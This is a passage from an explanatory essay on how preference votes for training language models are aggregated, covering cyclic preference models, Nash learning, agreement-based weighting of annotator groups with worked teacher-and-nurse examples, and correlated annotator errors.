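| Score plus cyclic part | Predicts 67% for each majority | Predicts 80%, 60% and 60% |

There is little evidence that these richer models are needed. Huang, Li and colleagues tested theirs on cycles they had constructed. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which introduced the cyclic part, also used constructed cycles, made by switching criteria between comparisons, for example preferring one response for honesty and another for helpfulness. These tests show that the models can learn a cycle when one exists. On RewardBench 2, an ordinary benchmark, adding the cyclic part to a small model improved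 the result by only 1.23%.

Nash learning also protects minorities less than the bakery example suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties and one response beats every other, the trained model always writes that response. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes, so the model always writes the fourth. With only two responses and a 51–49 split, the model never writes the response that the 49% prefer. They also show that a response that beats every other becomes rare as the number of responses grows (with three annotators and $n$ responses, the probability that one exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$), but this result depends on the same assumptions as their theorem about cycles.

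Koriyama and Liang also object that preparing for the strongest possible opponent is pessimistic and may be the wrong aim for a language model. The person considering a bakery has no opponent. A random mix would give someone like Kofi his favourite reply a third of the time, while a model that first asked what kind of help the user wanted could give it to him every time.

### United and divided groups

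The cycle would be the same if Kofi, Lena and Marek were three large, unanimous groups, so unity within groups doesn't prevent a cycle between them. A developer might still want to give a united group more influence than a divided one, on the theory that its members have worked out what they think.

Suppose 70 teachers and 30 nurses compare two replies to a parent whose child has a mild fever. Reply A recommends keeping the child at home, and reply B recommends school if the child feels well. The teachers prefer A by 49 votes to 21, and the nurses prefer B by 27 to 3, so A wins by 52 votes to 48.

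The developer could favour the more united group by applying RGPO's agreement score to groups instead of single comparisons and weighting each person by their group's score. The score is 1 minus the entropy, a standard measure of how divided a group is, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.

| Group | Votes for A | Votes for B | Weight per person | Weighted A | Weighted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
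| 70 teachers | 49 | 21 | 0.12 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 30 nurses | 3 | 27 | 0.53 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | | 7.4 | 16.8 |

B now has about 69% of the weighted vote. The best-fitting score gap changes from 0.08 in A's favour to 0.82 in B's, although nobody has changed their mind.

Like the coherence weights for phone users, this rule penalises the teachers twice for disagreeing with each other. Their disagreement already reduces their effect on an ordinary count, in which 70 teachers give A a lead of only 28 votes while 30 nurses give B a lead of 24. The rule also oddly gives each of the three nurses who prefer A about 4.5 times the weight of a teacher who prefers A, purely because most other nurses disagree with her.

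The result also depends on how the developer groups the annotators. Suppose the 49 teachers who chose A work in primary schools and the other 21 in secondary schools. If the developer counts them as two groups, both are unanimous and get full weight, and A wins with 59% of the weighted vote.

Small groups also have an unfair advantage, because they are more often unanimous by chance. If three people choose by tossing coins, they all agree a quarter of the time, and their average weight is 0.31. With 30 people, the average weight is about 0.02.

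### When unity is evidence

Agreement within a group can be evidence for an answer when the question has a right answer and people reach theirs independently. If nurses are right about fevers 90% of the time and teachers 70%, we would expect splits of 90–10 and 70–30. Each nurse's vote should then have a weight of 2.20 and each teacher's 0.85, and B wins easily. But the same votes are also consistent with A being right and 90% of the nurses sharing a mistake.

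Questions with known answers could distinguish these cases. If the nurses' answers to those questions earn them extra weight, that weight should also apply to questions on which they disagree with each other.

Shared sources make unity much less informative. All 30 nurses may have attended the same training day, in which case their agreement partly repeats what the trainer told them. If the correlation between any two members' errors is $\rho$, a group of $n$ people provides about as much information as

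$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, 30 nurses are worth about three. A shared source also makes the group more united, so the entropy rule would increase the nurses' weight just when the developer ought to reduce it.

A group can also agree because the people who would disagree are not in it. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, checked the pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2, and they followed guidelines written for each pair. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this approach makes judgements more consistent but may miss minority preferences. People who follow the same instructions should agree more often, whether or not the instructions suit the people who will use the model.

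Where the developer wants to know what people like, or has given annotators the authority to decide, a divided group has done nothing wrong. Teachers who disagree about the right tone for a worried parent are reporting a real difference between teachers. Weighting by unity would also give groups a reason to hide their dissent. (Coherent extrapolated volition gives agreement a different role, as a condition for acting at all and not as a source of extra votes.)

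If the nurses all agree on the fever question, a developer can ask each of them privately why they chose B and where they learned it. If most of them name the same training day, the developer should check what the trainer told them. It would also help to ask nurses who trained elsewhere under different guidance. If they also choose B, and for their own reasons, their agreement is better evidence than another 30 votes from the first hospital.
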